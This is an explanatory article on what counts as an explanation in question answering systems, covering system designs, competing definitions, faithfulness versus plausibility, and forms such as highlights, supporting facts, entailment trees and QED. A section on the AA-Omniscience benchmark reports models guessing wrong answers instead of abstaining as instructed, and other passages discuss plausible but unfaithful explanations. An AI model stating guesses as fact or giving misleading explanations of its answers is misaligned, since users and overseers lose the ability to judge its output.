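# What counts as an explanation in question answering systems

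## What does a question answering system do, and what about it might need explaining?

A question answering (QA) system is a computer program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, such as a name, a date, a number or a few sentences. A traditional search engine instead returns a list of documents for the person to read. The field goes back to the early 1960s, when the program BASEBALL answered questions about one year of Major League games. About a decade later, LUNAR answered questions about the geology of the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back. Experts had compiled each program's facts by hand, so neither could answer anything outside its subject. In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. General-purpose language models such as GPT and Gemini now answer questions on nearly any topic.

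Many question answering systems return something with the answer, such as a source passage, a link or a paragraph of reasoning. People tend to call all of these "explanations", though researchers disagree about what the word covers. What needs explaining depends partly on how the system produced the answer and partly on what the user wants to know.

In *QED*, Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) proposed a way of breaking the explanation of an answer into steps that a person can check. They illustrated it with the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" According to the short encyclopedia passage that comes with the question, Hayao Miyazaki wrote and directed the film, a Japanese animated fantasy from 2004, and Toshio Suzuki produced it. Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel of the same name. The right answer is Miyazaki, but because the passage mentions two writers, anyone who overlooks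 the word "film" could easily answer Jones.

### The main designs

Some systems look the answer up in a database, often a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between things. A graph might hold one entry for the film, another for Miyazaki, and a "screenwriter" link between them. The program translates the question into a formal query, roughly "find whoever has the screenwriter link to this film", and runs it. Anyone who can read the query can see what the program looked up. Errors usually come from the translation. The graph may also hold an entry for the novel under the same title, and "wrote" could mean either the screenwriter link or the author link. If the program picks the novel and the author link, the query will run correctly but return Jones.

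Other systems find answers in text. A reading model takes a question and a passage and picks the span (an unbroken run of words) that best answers the question. In the baseline model that Lamm and colleagues built, each candidate span gets a numerical representation made from its first and last words. A small neural network turns that representation into a score, and the model picks the span with the highest score. For the film question, the candidates would include all three names in the passage. The system can highlight the chosen name to show the person where the answer is. But the score results from many calculations with learned weights, and almost nobody could tell from reading those weights why one name scored higher than another.

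Usually no one gives the system the right passage, so many designs add a search step. A retriever searches a large collection, such as Wikipedia, for documents that seem relevant, and a reader then finds the answer in them. Facebook's DrQA worked this way. Either component can fail. If the retriever returns only a page about the novel, even an excellent reader will probably answer Jones and highlight a sentence that is true of the novel.

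A language model can answer questions without consulting documents. It learned to predict the next word across a huge quantity of text, and much of the information in that text is stored in its numerical parameters. When someone asks who wrote the film, the model generates the answer piece by piece. Researchers call this closed-book question answering, after closed-book exams. The model has not retrieved a passage to base its answer on, and if the person asks for a source, it generates that the same way.

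A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches text, adds it to the question, and asks a language model to answer from it, often with citations. This gives the person something to check. However, retrieving a document does not prove that the model used it, because the model may have been able to produce the same answer from its parameters alone.

### Three questions about one answer

Suppose a system answers "Hayao Miyazaki". A person may want to know why that answer is true. The first sentence of the passage shows that it is, because it identifies Miyazaki as the film's writer. This kind of reason is a justification. It supports the answer whether or not the system used it, so someone who had never seen the system could point to the same sentence.

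Even when the passage supports the answer, it may not explain why the system gave it. Suppose a crude program always returns the first person named. On this passage it correctly returns Miyazaki, and it could display the first sentence as support. That sentence shows that the answer is right, but not that the program chose it by the first-name rule. If someone rearranged the passage to begin with the novel, the program would return Jones. An engineer looking for faults needs to know about that rule, but someone who only wants to know about the film doesn't. Lamm and colleagues argue that explanations can help both users, who have to decide how far to trust a system, and builders, who have to debug and extend it.

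A person must also decide whether to accept the answer. A justification or an account of how the system works can help, but the person may instead rely on the system's track record or look the answer up elsewhere. The difference between a justification and an account of how the system works matters most when the answer is wrong. If the system wrongly returns Jones, nobody can soundly justify the claim that Jones wrote the film. There may still be a good account of why the system gave that answer, for instance that the words "written by" are right beside Jones's name in the passage. The person needs something that draws attention to the word "film".

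Sometimes the system cannot choose an answer on its own because the choice depends on what the person meant. Lamm and colleagues point out that if the question drops the word "film", both Miyazaki and Jones become reasonable answers. They suggest that a system could return both, each with the assumption behind it.

In *A Road-map Towards Explainable Question Answering*, Shekarpour and Alshargi (2019) complained that QA systems did not tell people why they had chosen an answer, why they had rejected the other candidates, or whether a failure came from the model or the data. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment, but it includes a useful list of questions users might ask, adapted from a US defence research programme on explainable AI: why this answer, why not another, when does the system succeed, when does it fail, when is it confident enough to trust, and how can it correct an error.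 Oddly, the list does not directly include why the answer is true, though their proposed interface has tools for tracing where information came from and checking it. They also accept that many questions need no explanation, such as where to find a nearby Italian restaurant, but they say health-care providers cannot fully rely on an answer without one.

### What expert systems explained

Designers of expert systems had run into these differences decades earlier. These systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, drew conclusions from specialist knowledge, typically if-then rules that people had written by hand. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Ericsson's research arm, describes how their explanations developed. First-generation systems printed a trace of the rules that had led to the conclusion. A trace for the film question might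 read: "The page lists Miyazaki as the film's writer. If a page lists someone as a work's writer, that person wrote the work. Therefore, Miyazaki wrote the film."

A trace is an excellent record of the rules that the program applied, but it disappointed people because it left out the system's general goals and its strategy for reaching them. A doctor could read that a diagnostic program had applied rules 12, 40 and 7, and check each one, without learning why the program had followed that line of inquiry. Second-generation systems therefore stated the strategy as well. A medical program, for example, might report that it was ruling out the dangerous causes before the common ones.

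Researchers then looked for what they called deep explanations, in which the system would try to work out what the user already knew and answer accordingly. Čyras and colleagues report a view in the literature that explanations from such systems still fall short, partly because they do not give the rationale behind each step. A trace shows that the program applied a rule, but not why anyone should believe the rule. That reason may be known only to the specialist who wrote it.

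Trying to fit explanations to the user led researchers to consider the explainee, the person who receives the explanation. Čyras and colleagues recommend that designers start from what the explainee intends to do with the explanation, which might be to learn from a surprising result, confirm an expected one, or act. The doctor and the programmer who maintains the rules are different explainees, and the programmer may want a trace that the doctor finds tedious.

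### How often current models guess

A language model has no comparable list of rules to print. Meanwhile, deciding whether to accept an answer has become more pressing, because leading models still often guess when they lack the relevant knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this built by their firm, Artificial Analysis. Its expert-level questions require short, exact answers in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model gets no documents or tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, and told that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly.

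A second model grades the results. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. From these grades Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, derives what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

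hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right, and gives the share that it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. People can easily misread it as the chance that any given answer is wrong.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it failed to get right. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, late October 2026) reports a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

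Argon answered about 48% of all the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 4% of the remaining 52%, or about 2% of the whole test. A model with Argon's accuracy and Astra's rate would give wrong answers to about 31% of the whole test. Astra itself gives fewer wrong answers than that because it gets more questions right. Artificial Analysis ranked it second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

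Models that answer more questions correctly do not reliably hallucinate less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, ten points more than Argon, yet its hallucination rate was 11%. OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50%, and the newer version's rate was higher. These figures date quickly. By 18 November Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

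The test's design limits how far its results generalise. Its designers chose questions that leading models find hard, and for the current version they removed those that had become too easy, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October. We should therefore not expect 59% on easier questions, such as those about famous films, and scores from 2025 are not comparable with these. The models had no documents to consult, so the rates do not show how often a RAG system goes wrong. The grading marks both a wrong guess and a false belief picked up in training as incorrect, so it cannot separate them. A low rate also does not show that a model is useful, since a model that abstained from every question would have a rate of zero.

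### Accepting and rejecting answers

A reader may not be able to tell from the wording that one of these answers is wrong, since a language model can state a guess as fluently as a fact. The system could attach a probability to each answer. That number is calibrated confidence if it matches how often the system is right, so that seven in ten of the answers it gives at 70% are correct. But a system that is right half the time can attach 50% to every answer and be perfectly calibrated without helping the reader tell which answers are correct.

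The person using the system has to pick out its wrong answers. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, as when someone reads "Jones" and believes it. Under-reliance means rejecting right ones. For example, someone who remembers Jones's name from the cover of the novel might dismiss the answer "Miyazaki".

Reducing over-reliance is easy if under-reliance is allowed to grow, and the reverse is also true. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time never under-relies on it but catches no mistakes, while someone who rejects every answer avoids the mistakes but loses the 90% that are correct. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, moves them towards accepting everything. To improve error detection, which means accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones, an explanation has to affect people differently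 when the system is wrong.

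## What do researchers mean when they call an answer explained?

Researchers describe many systems as explaining their answers, but few researchers state what would count as an explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models, all from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% of the papers formally defined what an explanation should achieve. This figure is approximate, because the team answered 25 of the questions by hand and agreed with the language model on 88% of them. The existing definitions for question answering disagree on whether an explanation has to be about the system at all.

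### Four definitions and one film

Shekarpour and Alshargi set the broadest standard. They define an explainable question answering system as one that finds the answer with an "explainable computational model" and presents it through an "explainable interface". The definition is circular on its own, but they specify what each part requires. The model must make the reasons for its choices at every step available to anyone involved who asks, including users, developers, data publishers and policymakers. The interface must let the user find out who first published a piece of information, how credible that source is, and whether anyone has manipulated the information since. For the film question, the user would need to be able to find out who wrote the passage and why the system took "wrote" to mean the screenplay, in addition to seeing the sentence about Miyazaki highlighted.

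Lamm and colleagues require much less of an explanation. A QED explanation first picks out one sentence that answers the question. For a question about the film *Howl's Moving Castle*, this is the first sentence of the passage. The explanation then pairs phrases that refer to the same thing, so "the film howl's moving castle" in the question goes with "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence. Finally, it includes an entailment, a step in which one statement's truth guarantees another's. In this example, if someone wrote and directed a film, that person wrote it. The explanation involves only the question, the passage and the answer, so it doesn't require a question answering system. Three of the paper's authors marked up the explanations in the QED dataset by hand. When a passage held a correct short answer, they could explain it this way 77% of the time. They couldn't do so for a question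 about where a crew filmed *And Then There Were None*, because the passage spreads the locations over several sentences.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) argue in *F1 is Not Enough!* that a good explanation contains all the information the model used to predict its answer and nothing else. In the output of existing systems, they found models that used sentences without displaying them ("silent facts") and displayed sentences that had nothing to do with the answer ("unused facts"). Their standard applies to wrong answers as well as right ones, because a user who can see what led to a wrong answer has a chance of noticing the mistake.

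*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses "explanation" for the supporting details that a language model usually adds to its answer. Kim and colleagues say that an explanation describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it, and that this is in line with everyday usage and much of psychology. They treat links to sources as separate from the explanation but acknowledge that others might include them, as Shekarpour and Alshargi would. Taken literally, their definition could not cover wrong answers, but they apply the word to any supporting details, and their experiment on how far people rely on language models included explanations of wrong answers.

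Applying the definitions to an example shows how they differ. Suppose a RAG system fetches the passage about the film, but its language model ignores it and answers "Hayao Miyazaki" from its parameters. The system then displays the first sentence of the passage and adds: "The question is about the film, so the answer is the film's writer." Kim and colleagues would call this an explanation, and it is a good one. It also has nearly everything that a QED explanation needs. But Schuff and colleagues would have to reject it, because the model did not use the displayed sentence.

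Conversely, a reading model might use only the second sentence of the passage, the one about the novel, and return "Diana Wynne Jones". If the system displays only that sentence, it meets the standard of Schuff and colleagues, and an alert reader will spot that the answer is about the wrong work. The sentence cannot show why the answer is correct, because the answer is wrong. It also cannot support a valid QED explanation, which would have to treat the film and the novel as the same thing.

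An explanation that shows "all and only the information used" can still omit what an engineer most wants to know, which is how the system chose its answer. The crude program that returns the first person named would meet this standard by displaying the first sentence, without revealing its rule. Schuff and colleagues rightly say that users need this information to reconstruct the model's reasoning, but it may not be enough.

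### Seeing how a model works

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already tried to sort out a similar confusion in machine learning generally, where researchers often called a model "interpretable" without saying what they meant. Lipton distinguished transparency, which means understanding how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which means getting useful information out of a trained model, whether or not this reveals how it works.

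Transparency has three senses. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The first-name program is simulatable because anyone could do its job by reading the page. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning. A database query that follows the "screenwriter" link from a film is decomposable, even if the database is too large to search by hand. The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, we can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Lipton noted that deep neural networks came with no such guarantee. Even with that guarantee, someone could still have no idea why a system answered "Jones".

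A model can have one of these properties without the others. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey of work on explaining search and language systems, reports that researchers regard rule-based systems, decision trees and sparse linear models as inherently explainable, but adds that the list is open to debate. Lipton had already disputed it, arguing that nobody can simulate a sufficiently long list of rules and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Weights that look easy to read can also mislead. A linear model may link vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age and weak immunity.

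Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, heat maps that colour the most influential words, and similar past cases. Lipton pointed out that the explanations people give are also post-hoc, since human brains are not transparent in any of the three senses. So is most of what question answering systems display, including the output of Lamm and colleagues' models. Lamm and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" only if it has a causal tie to the answer, so that changing the explanation changes the answer. They say their models do not meet this condition, because one component picks the answer and another works out which phrases match. They call the result a rationale, meaning that it looks like a justification but is not guaranteed to have a causal tie to the answer.

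Lipton warned that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to please people may produce misleading but plausible ones. He compared this to hiring and university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, turned that warning into a distinction that researchers still use. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a separate text generator trained on explanations that people have written will learn to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them reflect how the question answering model chose its answer.

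Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. That belief has legal consequences. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious. They hold researchers partly responsible, most of whom do not name the property they are evaluating, so users cannot know what they are getting.

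The stakes are much lower when the question is who wrote a film, but the same mistake is possible. Suppose the first-name program came with a text generator that added, "The question is about the film, so the answer is Miyazaki." The user would reasonably conclude that the program can tell a film from a novel. The answer and the reason are both right, but the user has learned something false about the program and may trust its wrong answer to the next question, where the passage begins with the novelist.

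An explanation can help people judge answers without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system displays a heat map with each answer. The map highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the first kind more convincing, so they will accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. But none of the maps accurately shows what influenced the model. The system would help someone who only has to accept or reject answers, though an engineer trying to repair the model would waste a lot of time on it.

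Jacovi and Goldberg do not think perfect faithfulness is achievable, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which tasks or inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses their definition and treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit the explanations that language models write for their own answers, partly because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

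Researchers also use these terms inconsistently. Jacovi and Goldberg found others using "persuasiveness" for plausibility, and "fidelity", "accountability" or "descriptive accuracy" for roughly what they call faithfulness. "Faithfulness" has another meaning too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in research on text generation, an output is faithful if the input supports it. By that standard, "Hayao Miyazaki" is faithful to the passage even when the model ignored the passage. A company that advertises faithful answers from its RAG system may therefore be promising only that the documents support them.

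### Who wants the explanation, and what for

We can sort the definitions by what is explained, what the explanation contains, who it is for, and what that person wants to do with it.

| Definition | What is explained | What it contains | For whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekarpour and Alshargi | The system's choices, and where its information came from | Reasons for each step, origin and credibility of sources | Users, developers, data publishers, policymakers | Deciding whether to trust the answer; holding the system to account |
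| Lamm and colleagues | How the passage supports the answer | A sentence, matching phrases and an entailment | Users and system builders | Checking answers, debugging, extending the system |
| Schuff and colleagues | Why the model chose the answer | All the information it used and nothing else | Users, including those with no technical background | Checking answers and understanding the model's reasoning |
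| Kim and colleagues | Why the answer is correct | Supporting details | People who put questions to language models | Judging how far to rely on the answer |

An explanation's content should depend most on its purpose. A person checking the film answer needs the sentence about Miyazaki and perhaps its source. An engineer debugging the first-name program needs its rule. Someone learning about the film may want to know that it and the novel have different writers, although the program never used that fact. An auditor needs to know whether the system regularly confuses films with the books they are based on, and has little use for any single answer. Saha and colleagues call an account of a model's overall behaviour a global explanation, and an account of one output a local explanation. All four definitions in the table mainly concern local explanations, so they are of little use to the auditor.

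Some people need an explanation to challenge a decision. Lipton discussed the right to explanation that European regulations were then proposing for people affected by automated decisions. Lipton argued that, to be useful, such an explanation must give clear reasons that someone could show to be false and offer some way of changing the decision if they are.

Practitioners have mixed purposes too. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods and let them choose more than one goal. About 59% wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to enhance trust, and 53% to debug models. Only 9% mentioned complying with regulations. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Still, it is a little worrying that so many wanted to enhance trust, because an explanation can raise trust in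 wrong answers too.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how an explanation is presented from where its information comes from. It argues that engineers and subject experts make greater demands on the origin of the information than ordinary users do, so designers, who are often told to write for ordinary users and not for engineers, have to consider origin separately from presentation. An ordinary user may be content with the sentence about Miyazaki, while an engineer will want evidence that the model used it. A technical specification from the standards body ISO (2025) also starts from the audience, organising methods of explanation by the objectives of "stakeholders", including academia, industry and policymakers.

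### What comparisons of definitions have found

Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles that reported user studies of systems such as search engines and recommenders. They collected the articles' definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "explainable AI" and sorted the words in them according to whether they concerned where or why an explanation is needed, whom it is for, what it contains or how the system conveys it. The word "understand" was common in definitions of all three terms. Definitions of "explanation" tended to focus on content, with words such as "justification" and "reason", while definitions of "explainable AI" more often included "transparency" and "inner workings". Counting words is a crude method, and many of the counts are tiny ("justification" appeared three times).

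Some of the reviewed definitions called for explaining a model's inner workings, and others only its outputs. Some counted only the features that had influenced an output as an explanation, while others counted anything that made the system easier to understand. Most referred to the audience simply as "users" or "humans", although earlier studies had shown that a data scientist and a manager, for example, need different explanations. Zhang and colleagues also found a mismatch between how researchers defined explainability, designed for it and evaluated it. Three of the studies measured "explainability" without specifying which aspect. The review's literature search ended in February 2024, so it may well have missed recent work on language models.

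In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language technology, and also found no consensus on what explainability means. The interviewees broadly agreed that a useful explanation should be faithful and simple. These requirements can conflict, since a faithful account of a large neural network is unlikely to be simple.

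Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger tried to settle what counts as an explanation for software in general, from coffee machines to traffic control. Their paper, *In Terms of Explainability* (August 2026), compares four existing definitions that look almost identical but have different consequences. One requires an explanation to make any representative member of a target group understand the thing being explained, while another requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. If the sentence about Miyazaki leaves some of its intended readers confused, it fails the stricter definition but could still meet the looser one.

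Leue and colleagues started with a looser, unified definition, in which an explanation is information that helps a representative of a target group understand something about a system, in a given context and with a given goal. After working through two invented traffic scenarios, they decided that people need explanations to be correct, and revised the definition to cover only "provably correct" information that "measurably" helps. They count information as provably correct only if one can deduce it from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings.

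That might be feasible for a program that runs database queries. But nobody has a provably correct model of how a large language model reaches its answers, so under the revised definition nothing such a model writes about its own reasoning would count as even a bad explanation. Leue and colleagues concede that these extra conditions "are not necessary for explanations", which makes it odd to put them in the definition. They also acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically and that their case study was small.

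### One definition or several?

Leue and colleagues want a single definition mainly because of standards. An inspector cannot certify that a system is explainable unless everyone agrees on what that involves. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis of the EU's AI Act that found its rules too abstract to yield specific measurements. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a scientific argument. They say that researchers have developed methods before deciding what the methods are for, which makes results hard to compare or build on. They consider the objection that agreement may emerge by itself, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came long before the theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because its models' predictions kept improving, and that research on explanation has no equivalent.

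Vague terms also make claims hard to criticise. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accuses some defenders of explainable AI of using the ambiguity to stay flexible when they face critical evaluations. If an explanation turns out to be unfaithful, a defender can say it was meant to be helpful, and vice versa.

But the same paper sets out a glossary of working definitions, which it uses consistently, rather than proposing a universal definition. Lipton similarly argued that interpretability is not one concept, so anyone who claims it should fix a specific definition and then provide evidence that the model or method meets it. The philosophical paper *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) defends a "strongly pluralist stance", which holds that the same phenomenon can have several acceptable explanations and that the context determines which is preferable.

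The pluralists seem to have the better case, though the two camps disagree less than it sounds. The harm comes from using one word for several things without saying so, and labels are enough to prevent that. Although Moshkovitz and colleagues insist on foundations, they want definitions that reflect what an explanation is for, and debugging and decision support will need different ones. Even the first version of Leue and colleagues' definition leaves the audience, the context and the goal to be specified, and an engineer and a film fan would specify them differently.

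A form like that cannot settle whether an explanation has to be faithful, because that depends on the explanation's purpose. An auditor should insist on faithfulness, but someone who only wants to know who wrote a film can manage without it if the supporting sentence is genuine and about that film. A developer could therefore label the film system's output "a sentence that supports the answer, for readers who want to check it" and claim nothing more. To claim that the model relied on the sentence, the developer would need separate evidence, such as a test of whether the answer changes when the sentence is deleted from the passage.

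## What forms can an explanation of an answer take?

The simplest way to explain an answer is to mark part of the text it came from. Other forms add something the text does not contain, such as a reason in someone's own words or the steps of an argument. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, reviewed 65 datasets of explanations, most of them marked or written by people, and sorted them into highlights, free text and structured explanations. Researchers use such datasets to train models to explain their answers, so a model may leave out whatever the annotators left out.

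### Highlighted words

A highlight is a selection of words, phrases or sentences from the text. People can mark it by hand, or a program can give each word an importance score and colour the highest-scoring ones. A simple method deletes one word at a time and records how much the model's score for its answer falls. Other methods use numbers from inside the model, such as attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each word when it processes the others.

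The deletion method can underrate repeated words. If a text contains the word "great" twice, the model can still use one copy when the other is deleted, so both may get low scores even though the model relied on the word. Hand-marked highlights have a similar problem. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that marking one "great" is a valid justification, but the model may have used the other.

Researchers usually want a highlight to be short and sufficient, meaning that the marked words are enough to reach the same prediction. Some also want it to be comprehensive, meaning that the remaining words no longer support the prediction. For example, one review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer won't waste any more words on it. The quoted phrase is sufficient to show that the review is negative, but it isn't comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words shows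 the same thing. Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that a valid highlight must be sufficient but need not be comprehensive.

Highlighting cannot explain every answer. If a system says that a comment contains no personal attack, its reason is the absence of attacking words, which leaves nothing to highlight. Highlights also don't show how the marked words fit together. A heat map for the question about *Howl's Moving Castle* might colour "film", "written" and "Miyazaki", and it could look the same if the model had mistaken Miyazaki for the novel's author.

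### Supporting facts

Whole sentences are easier to read than scattered words. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA*, a dataset of about 113,000 questions, by showing crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two related Wikipedia articles and asking for a question that required both. For each question, the workers then marked what Yang and colleagues call supporting facts, the sentences that determined the answer.

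In one example, the first paragraph is about *Return to Olympus*, an album by the band Malfunkshun, and the second is about another band, Mother Love Bone. The question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. The second paragraph shows that this was Andrew Wood, and the first shows that he had been Malfunkshun's lead singer. The worker marked five of the eight sentences.

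These five sentences contain everything readers need, but they still have to notice that Wood connects the two bands. The list doesn't put the sentences in order or separate the crucial ones from the background. Another worker might well have left out the sentence saying that Mother Love Bone formed in Seattle in 1987. Workers agreed less about supporting facts than about answers, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing the facts is more subjective. Yang and colleagues had at least three more people answer each of 1,000 questions. The original worker's answer and chosen sentences both exactly matched the closest new responses only 52% of the time.

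To produce supporting facts automatically, Yang and colleagues added a classifier to a reading model that estimates how likely each sentence is to be a supporting fact. The classifier shares its lower layers with the part of the model that finds the answer. Training the two together raised the answer's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, from 56.2 to 58.3. When the model read only the sentences that workers had marked as supporting facts, it scored 67.0, which suggests that the workers had mostly marked the right ones.

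However, the classifier learns only to pick sentences that a person would mark, so the model can still rely on silent facts.

HotpotQA is still in use, and is one of the datasets in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). In one standard version of the test, described by Schuff and colleagues, the system gets ten articles, eight of them distractions. Researchers can then score the system's explanations by comparing the sentences it picks with those the workers marked.

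### Free-text rationales

A highlight cannot express a fact that the explanation needs but the text leaves unstated. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. One sentence says that a race dog is running on a track, and the other says that it is running around its yard. The explanation for why they conflict is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard," which neither sentence says.

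A free-text rationale can use any words and bring in outside knowledge. Crowd workers wrote such rationales for CoS-E, a dataset covering multiple-choice questions about common sense. *ExplainCPE* (2023), which introduced a set of explanations for a Chinese pharmacist exam, describes a later dataset, ECQA, with explanations for 11,000 similar questions. These include lists of positive and negative properties as well as running text. Developers can train a model on such examples, or simply ask a current language model for an explanation.

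The quality of free-text explanations is hard to control. In one version of CoS-E, the explanation "rivers flow trough valleys", misspelling included, appears for 529 different questions, probably because of a single annotator. To prevent lazy answers, e-SNLI excludes explanations that matched any of 56 templates, but the remaining ones still largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that some patterns may be how people naturally explain that kind of question, in which case they are not a defect and the dataset should adopt the structure openly.

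Annotators also often have to explain an answer that someone else chose. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that if annotators doubt the answer, their explanation "may be at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". A model trained on these examples learns to justify an answer that has already been chosen. Free text also doesn't have to identify its evidence, so a reader who doubts the claim about race tracks has no source to check.

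### Entailment trees

An entailment tree sets out the whole argument for an answer, from known facts at the leaves to the root, which restates the question and answer as one statement. Each step draws a conclusion from two or more facts or earlier conclusions. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) presents EntailmentBank, a collection of 1,840 such trees for school science questions.

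One of their models produced a tree for the question of whether cheese will melt in the fridge:

1. Things in a cold place stay cold, and a refrigerator cools things. Therefore, something in a refrigerator will stay cold.
2. The cheese is in the fridge. Therefore, the cheese will stay cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in cold temperatures. Therefore, the cheese will not melt.

A reader who disagrees can point to the exact step or fact that seems wrong, which is much harder with free text. Dalvi and colleagues count a step as an entailment if a person would typically infer it, even if it doesn't follow by strict logic. In one of their examples, rhinoceroses and horses "might share a common ancestor" because they have similar characteristics.

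Trees are expensive to make. Three trained students spent about 20 minutes on each question, and the dataset took around 600 paid hours. An average tree has 7.6 nodes (facts and conclusions) and 3.2 steps.

Dalvi and colleagues then trained language models to build trees in three versions of the task. Given only the necessary facts, the model produced a perfect tree 35.3% of the time. Given 30 sentences, some of them irrelevant, it did so 25.6% of the time. When the system had to find the facts in a large collection, the rate fell to 2.9%, partly because the search step found only about two thirds of the sentences needed. These figures are somewhat too low, because the automatic scoring rejects valid trees that differ in structure from the annotators' version. When people judged 50 sampled trees from the easiest version, they accepted 58%.

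Some trees had serious errors. For a question about whether someone can see a person in a dark room, the model chose the right facts but combined them to conclude that the person is visible, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to support. *METGEN* (2022) describes a later system that builds the tree one step at a time, scoring the possible steps and keeping several partial trees.

The models received the correct answer as part of their input, so even a perfect tree only justifies that answer. A well-formed tree can also start from false facts. The model that wrote the cheese example had no documents and generated every sentence itself, including the facts. Dalvi and colleagues judged about 35% of its trees valid and informative in a sample covering several subjects, and they warn that such models sometimes generate false or nonsensical facts. They also left open which parts of a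 tree to show people, since few readers would want all three steps about the cheese.

### QED, step by step

QED (from the Latin for "that which was to be shown") records how a single sentence answers a question. It covers less ground than an entailment tree but is more precise about language. For the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?", the process goes as follows.

1. The annotator selects the sentence that answers the question, here the first in the passage.
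2. The annotator marks the answer in that sentence, "Hayao Miyazaki".
3. The annotator links phrases that refer to the same thing. "The film howl's moving castle" in the question goes with "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence. Lamm and colleagues call this link a referential equality.
4. A program replaces the linked phrases with X and the answer with ANSWER, which leaves an entailment pattern:

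> **If** X is a 2004 Japanese animated fantasy film written and directed by ANSWER,
> **then** ANSWER wrote X.

The pattern no longer mentions Miyazaki or the title, so the reader can check the inference separately from the names.

Formally, the explanation is a triple ⟨*s*, *e*, *a*⟩. If we number the words of the question from 1 to 7 and the words of the passage from 1 upwards, we can write each part as positions in the text:

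- *s* is the sentence, given by its first and last words. Here *s* = (1, 16), ignoring the full stop.
- *e* is the list of referential equalities, each pairing a phrase in the question with one in the sentence. Here *e* = [((3, 7), (1, 3))].
- *a* is the list of answers, each pairing the answer as it appears in the sentence with its full form in the passage. Here *a* = [((15, 16), (15, 16))].

The two halves of *a* are identical because the sentence already gives Miyazaki's full name. They differ when the sentence uses a pronoun. For example, a passage might introduce Simona Halep and then continue, "She won Wimbledon in 2019." If the question is who won, the answer in the sentence is "She" and the full form is "Simona Halep".

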